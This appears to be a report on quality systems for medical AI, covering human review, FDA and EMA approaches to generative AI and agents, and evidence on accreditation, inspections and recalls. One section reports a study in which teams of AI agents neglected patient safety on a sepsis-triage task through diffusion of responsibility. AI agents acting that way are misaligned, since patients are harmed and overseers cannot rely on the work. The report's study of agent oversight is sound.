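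Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the bias by not showing radiologists the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The trial found that one radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

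Human review can also make results worse when the model is better than the reviewer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom had access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, those with access scored 76% and those without 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model got right. A newer trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Both trials used prepared cases, so nobody had to examine a patient or notice that part of the history was missing.

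### What a review step must show before it counts

A hospital should treat review as a control that needs its own validation. It could test radiologists on old films with confirmed diagnoses, attaching wrong results to some of them. Waiting for real errors would take too long, because the X-ray tool misses 40 collapsed lungs a year, or about four per radiologist if ten share the work equally.

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that its radiologists catch more than 90% of the tool's errors. By the same formula that gave 299 vials, they would have to catch 29 out of 29 errors. To keep the radiologists from learning to distrust the tool, the hospital could limit wrong results to 5% of the test films. The test would then need 580 films, or 58 for each radiologist. It would measure the department's average, so it could miss one weak reviewer. The radiologists may also be more careful when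 they know they are being tested.

A high score would not be enough by itself. Before relying on review, the hospital should be able to show that:

- **The reviewer sees the dangerous errors in time.** For the X-ray tool, this means a limit on how long an unflagged film can wait.
- **The reviewer has evidence that did not come from the model.** Where possible, she should record her own opinion before she sees the AI's.
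- **Disagreeing is practical.** She needs enough time, and rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it.
- **Someone else looks for patterns.** A person outside the department should compare results across months, scanners and groups of patients.
- **The whole arrangement beats what it replaced.** A trial run can compare the radiologists and the tool together with the old queue.

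If the hospital cannot show these things, it should test the model as if nobody would check its output. Some makers have met that standard. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist re-reading the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases, with a specificity of 90.7%, and met the targets set in advance for the FDA.

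## Can generative AI and AI agents be brought under these quality systems?

Generative AI fits these quality systems only when its maker narrows the task enough to define what counts as a wrong output and test for it. This can be done for a model that drafts one kind of document from one patient's record, but not for a general assistant that answers whatever a doctor types, even if its answers are repeatable. AI agents, which carry out several steps and use other software, also need limits on what they may do without a person's approval.

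The example here is an assistant that drafts discharge summaries. A discharge summary is a record for the patient's family doctor of what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what still needs doing. The assistant uses a language model to draft each one from the patient's hospital record, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it.

### Four assumptions that stop holding

Validation starts from a product's intended use. The X-ray tool has a narrow one, which is to look for collapsed lungs. The discharge assistant's maker can write an equally narrow statement, but if the software accepts typed instructions, a doctor may ask it whether to restart the patient's blood thinner, and it will probably answer. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA acknowledges that open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make it harder to confine a product's intended use.

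Testers also need to know what the model will receive. For the vial camera, an engineer can list the defects, vial sizes and lighting conditions. A hospital record mixes test results, typed notes and letters from other hospitals, in far too many combinations to list. If a hospital commonly prescribes 100 drugs, a patient taking five of them could be on any of about 75 million combinations. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

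Someone also has to decide whether each output is right, which is less clear-cut than whether a vial is cracked. Two good doctors will write different summaries of the same hospital stay, and both may be acceptable, so testers have to look for particular faults, such as a missing drug or an invented fact. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a tool that summarises a conversation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed. Small error rates also add up over a long text. If a summary contains 40 facts and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

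The older methods also assume that a product behaves the same way each time. But the assistant may produce two drafts from the same record, one that mentions a worrying kidney result and one that omits it, and a tester who saw only the first draft would pass the assistant.

### Repeatable output does not limit the task

Variable output is the easiest of these problems to reduce. The maker can keep the model's version and instructions constant and turn off the random choice of words, which makes most outputs repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose that, with random choice on, the model fails to mention a discontinued drug in 3% of drafts. A second draft for the same patient may include the drug that the first left out. If the maker turns random choice off, the model will omit the drug every time for some patients and never for others, and the overall rate may still be about 3%.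 Engineers can then reproduce the omission and check a correction, but a doctor who asks for a second draft will get the same omission again.

No such setting limits open-ended use, because the model will still answer the question about the blood thinner. The maker has to restrict the product around the model. It could remove the text box, accept only the record of the patient being discharged, and copy the drug list directly from the prescribing system. Each restriction reduces what has to be tested but also makes the tool less flexible for doctors.

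One company, UpDoc, seems to have taken this approach with software that follows up patients between visits. The FDA cleared the software in December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared. Innolitics describes the software as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol. In September 2026, MedTech Dive still gave the FDA's count of authorised generative AI devices as zero, but that count may leave out products whose medical decisions follow a fixed protocol.

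### Europe reconsiders its ban

The draft Annex 22 avoids these problems by keeping generative AI out of critical tasks in drug manufacturing. A company could not, for example, let a language model decide whether a batch record contains an unexplained discrepancy. The 2025 consultation suggested some support for allowing such models, so the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss possible controls. It announced the workshop in *Good manufacturing practice*.

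The first day of the EMA's Annex 22 workshop was an open session for experts, and the second was closed to all but the group drafting the annex. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry associations (EFPIA, PDA and ISPE) to lead all six topics. The EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but these speakers represented associations whose members want to use the technology. The EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one by early December, so the arguments made there are not yet on the public record.

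The EMA's questions for the experts are public, and many concern guardrails, which are automatic checks that block or flag a bad output. The agency asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what should happen when they fail, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to generative AI regardless of the safeguards, and whether the safeguards could take so much work that using the model would make no sense.

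A guardrail for the discharge assistant could compare every drug and dose in the draft with the prescribing system and block any mismatch. This is ordinary software, which the hospital can validate in the usual way. It would catch an invented drug, but not a missing explanation of why the doctors stopped an old one.

Lifting the ban might not change much by itself. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the ban may not survive but that this doesn't matter, because language models conflict with other requirements in the draft:

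- A company must show that its test data played no part in training, but it usually doesn't know what the model's owner used for training.
- The draft calls for explanations of the model's decisions, but a language model produces its reasons after the fact.
- The draft relies on confidence scores to pick out doubtful cases, but a language model's probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. They show how likely each next word is.

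The first conflict is the easiest to resolve, because a drug company can test the model on confidential records that its staff wrote after the model's release. For the third, the company could have the model generate several drafts and send the case to a person if the drafts contradict each other, though this would miss any error that all the drafts shared. The EMA would therefore need to write new requirements as well as delete the exclusion.

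### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 describes a grid for judging risk. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for this and the other approaches it discusses. The grid's first axis is how independently a function acts, and the second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. The table shows the four positions on the first axis, with examples from the paper and possible functions of the discharge assistant.

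| Position | Example from the FDA's paper | Discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Lists the patient's current drugs |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Tells the doctor to restart the blood thinner |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Starting a set of clinical orders under supervision | Prepares prescriptions for a doctor to approve |
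| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Sends the prescriptions to the pharmacy itself |

The second axis can matter more than the first. According to Innolitics, the FDA rates advice on how to adjust a patient's insulin as high risk, even though the advice is only information. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts alone in both cases.

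The FDA would judge a product by what it does rather than what its label claims. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also review whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. A version of the assistant for patients could rank as higher risk than the version for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

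Covington points out that the grid does not settle which products are medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how it relates to the existing Classes I, II and III. The first gap matters most for the discharge assistant. The FDA notes that some documentation tools may not be devices, while Crowell & Moring advise companies to reassess any that also generate clinical content. Any quality controls a hospital applies to the assistant may therefore be voluntary, even though a wrong dose in a letter can harm a patient as much as one on a prescription.

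### Testing a device as doctors are tested

The FDA is considering a pre-sale competency assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test cases, and then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical use. It would test the finished product, including its instructions, guardrails and screens, because good results for the foundation model alone are weak evidence about a product built on it.

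Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements: three for safety, four for clinical skill, two for how well that skill holds up across conditions, and one for agents. Testers might check whether a product recognises emergencies without sending people to hospital unnecessarily, converts units correctly, and gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. The maker would use only the elements that suit its product.

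For clinical confirmation, the maker could run the product on old patient records, run it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, test it with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study of every product.

A hospital can find test cases for the discharge assistant much faster than for the X-ray tool, because every patient who goes home provides one. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would have 299 cases in less than six days. If none of those drafts contained a dangerous error, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors was below 1% for similar patients. Expert time is the scarce resource, because checking 299 drafts against full records would take about 150 hours at half an hour each.

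The FDA raises the possibility of using another language model to mark the drafts, as long as it is independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 drafts contain a dangerous error, and the marking model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the sound drafts. It would flag 179 drafts, 80 of them correctly. Clinicians could check those 179 in about 90 hours, but they would find the 20 missed errors only by reading unflagged drafts. If both models tend to make errors on the same kinds of notes, the marking model may miss many more dangerous errors.

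The FDA also has to decide what counts as good enough. For text with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether the product should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it. For discharge summaries, that could mean a letter written by a junior doctor at the end of a long shift. This is the fairest comparison, but the hospital would first have to measure how often its doctors make mistakes.

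As with the test kits for vial inspectors, a passing score is weaker evidence of how a model will handle an unusual case than of how a doctor will.

### Where would the pass marks come from?

Under device rules, acceptance criteria come from design inputs. Lenz objects that the FDA never discusses how to write design inputs for a product whose outputs vary, and thinks this question should arguably come before risk and testing. She is right, because a benchmark score can't show whether a product is good enough until someone has decided what the product must do.

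Requiring "an accurate summary" is as vague as requiring a "portable" device in the FDA's training example. The assistant's maker could require that every current drug appear with its dose, that the record support every diagnosis, and that the draft list every pending test result. It could then set a maximum error rate for each requirement. This is laborious but feasible for one type of document. Nobody could write a complete list of requirements for an assistant that answers any medical question.

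Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, which could confuse companies when they document the results in their quality systems.

Her other objection, that a generative product can get worse without a design change to trigger new verification, is harder to answer. The FDA's paper suggests rerunning benchmarks on a schedule as well as after changes, which a company could add to its own procedures without waiting for a new rule. Lenz thinks predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) could also help, but that the quality-system rule may need updating.

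### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering letting companies provide less evidence before sale if, once the product is on the market, they rerun benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and check for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a product in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy with a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but it's right that no test before sale can cover every kind of record the discharge assistant will read.

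The drawback is that patients are exposed to errors before anyone finds them. Suppose 40 hospitals each discharge 50 patients a day, and an update causes the share of summaries that still contain a dangerous error after doctors sign them to rise from 0.5% to 2%. Independent clinicians review 200 signed summaries each week and raise an alarm if they find four or more such errors. This rule would produce about one false alarm a year and detect the change in less than two weeks on average. By then, about 370 extra patients would have gone home with a dangerous error in their summary.

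The trade-off is therefore easier to defend when a family doctor or pharmacist is likely to catch an error before it does harm, and when the maker can switch the product off everywhere at once. It is hard to defend for software that acts immediately, such as an agent that starts treatment for a stroke.

The FDA may make little use of data collected after sale. Lenz notes that earlier guidance let the agency rely on such data when questions about effectiveness remained, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. A new pilot, TEMPO, goes further. It lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports, and one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

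### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Business groups want clear limits on what the FDA will regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the agency to refine them and exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that a badly judged framework could delay useful products or discourage investment.

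Some patient advocates want the FDA to regulate more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and said that current standards are too loose.

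An older disagreement is about whether the FDA needs new procedures at all. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the agency's advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. AdvaMed has a good case for a narrow product like the discharge assistant, since design inputs, validation and change control all still apply. The radiologists' case is stronger for products with no fixed task.

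### What to specify for an agent

Suppose the hospital now lets the discharge assistant act as an agent. After writing the summary, it orders the drugs the patient will take home, books a follow-up appointment and messages the family doctor. Each step depends on earlier ones, so errors add up. If the job takes ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, about one job in ten will contain an error.

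The hospital should first specify which records the agent may read and which actions it may take. For example, the agent might read only the record of the patient being discharged, and prepare prescriptions but not send them. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, because the model might not follow a written instruction. Factory methods work well for checking the limits. An engineer can log in with the agent's account, try each forbidden action and confirm that the system blocks it, and the result holds whatever the model writes.

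Stopping rules determine when the agent must hand over to a person. It might stop if two parts of the record disagree about an allergy, if the booking system returns an error, or if it has failed at the same step three times. The FDA's proposed benchmark for agents includes recognising tool errors and pausing for human approval before an irreversible action. Approval should focus on prescriptions, because a patient may already have taken a wrong drug by the time the error is found, whereas a wrong appointment is easy to cancel. A doctor who has to approve every small step may start approving all of them without reading.

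The hospital also has to name who is responsible for each kind of action and who can suspend the agent. Otherwise, the doctor may assume the pharmacist checks the agent's prescriptions, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor has already checked them. Covington reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

### When several agents share the work

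Responsibility can also get lost among the agents themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. None of the work was clinical, but in one task the agents had to build a program that used synthetic records to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

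No program could meet both of the researchers' goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each to meet the first goal. Discharging everyone else at $500 each would still leave the average at $1,445. The results therefore showed which goal the agents gave up.

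With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a new team will perform. A hospital would have to test the whole team on its own work.

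Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the assembled program less often, and less often fixed harm they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap but explained the recommender results less well.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Across the five models, teams with both measures caught about 32 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. The gain was 26 points with only a lead and 15 with only a specification, but the results of either measure alone varied from model to model.

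Like a drug maker's quality unit, the safety lead had authority over the whole result, but it was less independent because it was one of the coders and could rewrite the work it was judging. In other tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, which is closer to the drug maker's arrangement. On the one model for which they report this result in detail, teams with an ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

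The study used only Anthropic's models, and its sepsis and news tasks put safety in direct conflict with another goal, so the gaps could be smaller in routine work. Still, a hospital that uses several agents to prepare discharges could easily adopt both measures. The specification might require the drug list in the summary to match the prescriptions, and the safety lead would check the complete package before it reached the doctor. The hospital would still need a person with the power to stop the agents, because a safety lead that runs on the same model as the other agents may make the same mistakes.

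## Is there evidence that quality systems make products and care safer?

There is good evidence that inspections backed by penalties change what organisations do. The evidence that certificates protect patients is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on AI quality systems in hospitals. Drug and device makers have worked under quality-system rules for decades, but the rules apply to every company at once, so researchers have no similar companies without a quality system for comparison. The case for applying the rules to AI therefore rests partly on experience and partly on studies of related questions, such as whether certified firms or accredited hospitals do better than others.

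### Firms with certificates

ISO 9001 is the general quality-management standard from which ISO 13485 developed. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to later go out of business than those that did not. Injury rates among their workers fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

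*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* matched certified firms with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been about as large or as profitable. Three years after certification, the certified firms did significantly better financially, though the size of the gain depended on which firms they were compared with.

Neither result measures product safety. A certificate can help a firm survive simply because large customers refuse to buy from suppliers without one. Researchers can match firms on size and profit, but not on how well they are run.

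### Accredited hospitals

Selection is a problem in hospital studies too, because better hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation. Suppose accreditation has no effect on 100 hospitals of equal size. Fifty are well run, and 10% of their patients die within 30 days, compared with 11% at the other 50. If 40 of the well-run hospitals and 20 of the others are accredited, the average death rate is 10.3% in the accredited group and 10.8% in the rest, so accreditation would appear to save lives.

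Lam and colleagues found a difference of about that size in a large American study, published in *The BMJ* in 2018. They used the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 hospitals. Private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had inspected the other 1,063.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
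| Deaths within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand, but the difference in medical deaths did not. The ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, according to Advisory Board (2018). He found it worrying that even with this advantage, accredited hospitals did not do much better.

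The study compared two kinds of outside review, so it can't show what would happen to a hospital with neither. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve, and points to 170 published analyses, mostly favourable. The objection about outcomes is reasonable, but the appeal to published analyses is weaker because selection could have produced many of the favourable results.

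Other reviews are also fairly positive. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five did not. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. However, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compared trends before and after accreditation and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may even have risen. The researchers considered whether this was because accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, and heart attack patients are severely ill whichever hospital they go to.

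Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) avoided most of the selection problem by comparing each of 1,984 US hospitals with itself around the time of unannounced Joint Commission visits. Patients admitted during the visits were less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. The hospitals held the same accreditation throughout, so accreditation can't explain the difference. Staff probably behaved differently because surveyors were watching.

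The strongest test of certification is a randomized trial in Tanzania, *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021). The trial randomly assigned 237 private and faith-based health facilities to two groups. One group received an assessment against 170 standards, an improvement plan, training, mentoring visits, access to loans and a certificate for each level reached. The other received only the assessment. At least 18 months later, the supported facilities scored 4.4 percentage points higher on the standards than the comparison group.

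But their patients did not get better care. The researchers sent healthy fieldworkers to the facilities to pose as patients with illnesses such as asthma or tuberculosis. Staff managed 27% of them correctly in the supported group and 29% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Infection control was also similar in both groups. King and colleagues suggest that the programme may not have been intensive enough, or that the standards may have had too little to do with how staff treated patients. A hospital could have the same problem with AI if it wrote all the required policies but its radiologists kept using the X-ray tool as before.

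### Inspections with consequences

The clearest evidence that inspections improve safety comes from workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California chose at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales.

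In a Kenyan experiment, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (*Randomized Regulation*, 2022) divided 1,348 health facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get a new inspection regime. Government inspectors scored each facility on a patient-safety checklist, and a low score could lead to a warning or closure. Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers did their own scoring of the facilities. The average facility in the inspected markets had gained 0.49 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a facility from the median to the 69th percentile.

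Some of these facilities also had to display a letter grade from A to D, much like a certificate, but the grade made no difference to the results. Bedoya and colleagues put the cost of the Tanzanian programme at more than $8,000 per facility, at least 26 times the cost of the Kenyan inspections. They also calculate that comparable Kenyan facilities gained twice as many checklist points as the Tanzanian ones. However, the two programmes used different checklists, and the Kenyan team had no data on infections or deaths.

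The evidence for device factories concerns whether inspection results predict recalls. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, used data on 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). When an investigator was new to a plant, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one, Today's Medical Developments reports. If the investigator had been there before, the result did not predict recall risk. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

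The researchers suspect that investigators and managers become too familiar. They estimate that never sending the same investigator back would prevent about 100 recalls a year, for $800,000 in extra travel. That estimate depends on familiarity being the cause, and the study does not show that inspections prevent recalls. Still, a hospital that hires an outside auditor for its AI could change auditors every year or two at little cost.

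### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some of them many times, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share for all devices on the 510(k) route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, with 109 events.

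The study also found that devices whose public FDA summary reported no testing on patients or on patients' past data had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Some companies may have done this testing without publishing it. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in a follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But much of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall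 risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

Hardware mattered more, with a recall rate of 12.1% for devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone. The difference remained after adjustment. Ren and colleagues conclude that devices with missing study information are more likely to be recalled, but their interval for that effect runs from 16% less risk to 3.5 times the risk, which includes no effect. Both teams started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so the second study's sample is not independent of the first.

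### What a recall can and cannot show

A recall may mean that a quality system failed, because a faulty product got through design review and validation, or that it worked, because the company noticed the fault and acted on it. Suppose two companies each sell 100 AI tools, and each has ten tools with a serious fault. One company investigates complaints carefully and recalls eight. The other ignores most complaints and recalls two. The second company looks safer by number of recalls, but eight of its faulty tools are still in use, compared with two of the first company's.

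This makes one of Lee and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a publicly traded company may also have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to run a recall. The study would also miss faults that software makers corrected in an ordinary update, unless the FDA database recorded the update as a recall.

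The timing of fault discoveries is more informative than their number. If a hospital finds in the first month that an X-ray tool cannot read films from a common scanner, the maker's validation was probably poor, since a test on that scanner would have shown the fault. If the maker discovers after four years that a new type of chest drain causes the model to make errors, its monitoring probably worked. To compare two makers fairly, researchers would need to know how long each fault existed before the maker found it and how many patients it affected.

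### Has anyone evaluated a hospital's AI quality system?

No hospital appears to have published a before-and-after or comparative evaluation of its whole AI quality system that covers patient outcomes, staff time and cost. Lunde found that researchers have seldom tested how even the AI tools themselves affect patient outcomes.

There is some evidence on individual practices. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses in Romania who knew their hospital's written procedure for an AI early-warning system were more likely to follow it. Regular feedback from audits may also have helped, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell (odds ratio 1.56, interval 0.66 to 3.69). Even where nurses follow a procedure more often, that does not show that patients are safer. The Swedish breast-screening trial measured cancers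 but did not test a quality system.

Costs are just as unclear. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes how UW Health, in Wisconsin, monitors its AI with dashboards, a multidisciplinary committee and weekly reviews. The paper argues that hospitals which treat this as ordinary IT work may not notice that it takes staff away from other services. It also cites a six-month report from a New York health system that lists needs for training, integration and technical support, but the report's abstract doesn't quantify them. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found few formal economic evaluations of healthcare AI, and says their models often omit the cost of monitoring and retraining. Hospitals may therefore overestimate how much AI will save them.

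Mortality would be a poor outcome to measure in a first study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10.6% to 10.2%, researchers would need about 91,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. A network of 12 hospitals could instead introduce the quality system at six randomly chosen hospitals, and at the other six a year later. It could then compare how long X-rays showing a collapsed lung waited for a radiologist, how quickly staff noticed faults in the AI tool, and how many hours of work the quality system required. Randomizing the order would guard against selection bias, and every hospital would still get the system.

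### Paperwork and large organisations

Critics object that quality systems produce documents instead of safety, and that only large organisations can afford them. The Tanzanian trial gives the first complaint some support, since the facilities improved their scores without treating patients any better. The second probably has some support too, since some German cancer centres spend thousands of staff hours a year on one certification.

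There is evidence for the second complaint too. American hospitals were more likely to test AI on their own patients if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The researchers think some hospitals skip thorough testing because it is expensive, they lack the technical skills, or they believe nobody requires it.

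The usual reply is that effort can depend on risk. The FDA took this approach in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), its guidance on the software that device makers use in their factories and quality systems. The guidance does not cover software that is itself a medical device. A company identifies what each software function is for, then asks whether a failure could cause a quality problem that would foreseeably make a device unsafe. If so, the function is "high process risk" and needs more rigorous testing, such as a script with expected results written in advance. Otherwise, a tester can try the software out, look for likely errors and write a short record of the results. The FDA also encourages companies to rely on the system's own logs instead of collecting screenshots.

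The agency's examples of high process risk include software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. A camera that inspected devices the way the vial camera inspects medicines would be in this category, but complaint-tracking software normally would not.

A hospital could sort its AI tools the same way. If it has ten tools and a full validation takes 40 hours of staff time, fully validating all of them would take 400 hours. If only two could directly harm a patient and the other eight needed three hours each, the total would be 104 hours. But the people who judge the risk often have to do the testing as well, which gives them a reason to judge it low. Some tools are also riskier than they look. A language model that sorts complaints might seem like office software, but it could file three reports of missed collapsed lungs under "general feedback".

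Scaling effort to risk addresses the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about size. A small hospital can spend less time on its booking software, but the X-ray tool is as dangerous there as anywhere else, and the hospital sees too few collapsed lungs to test the tool without help.
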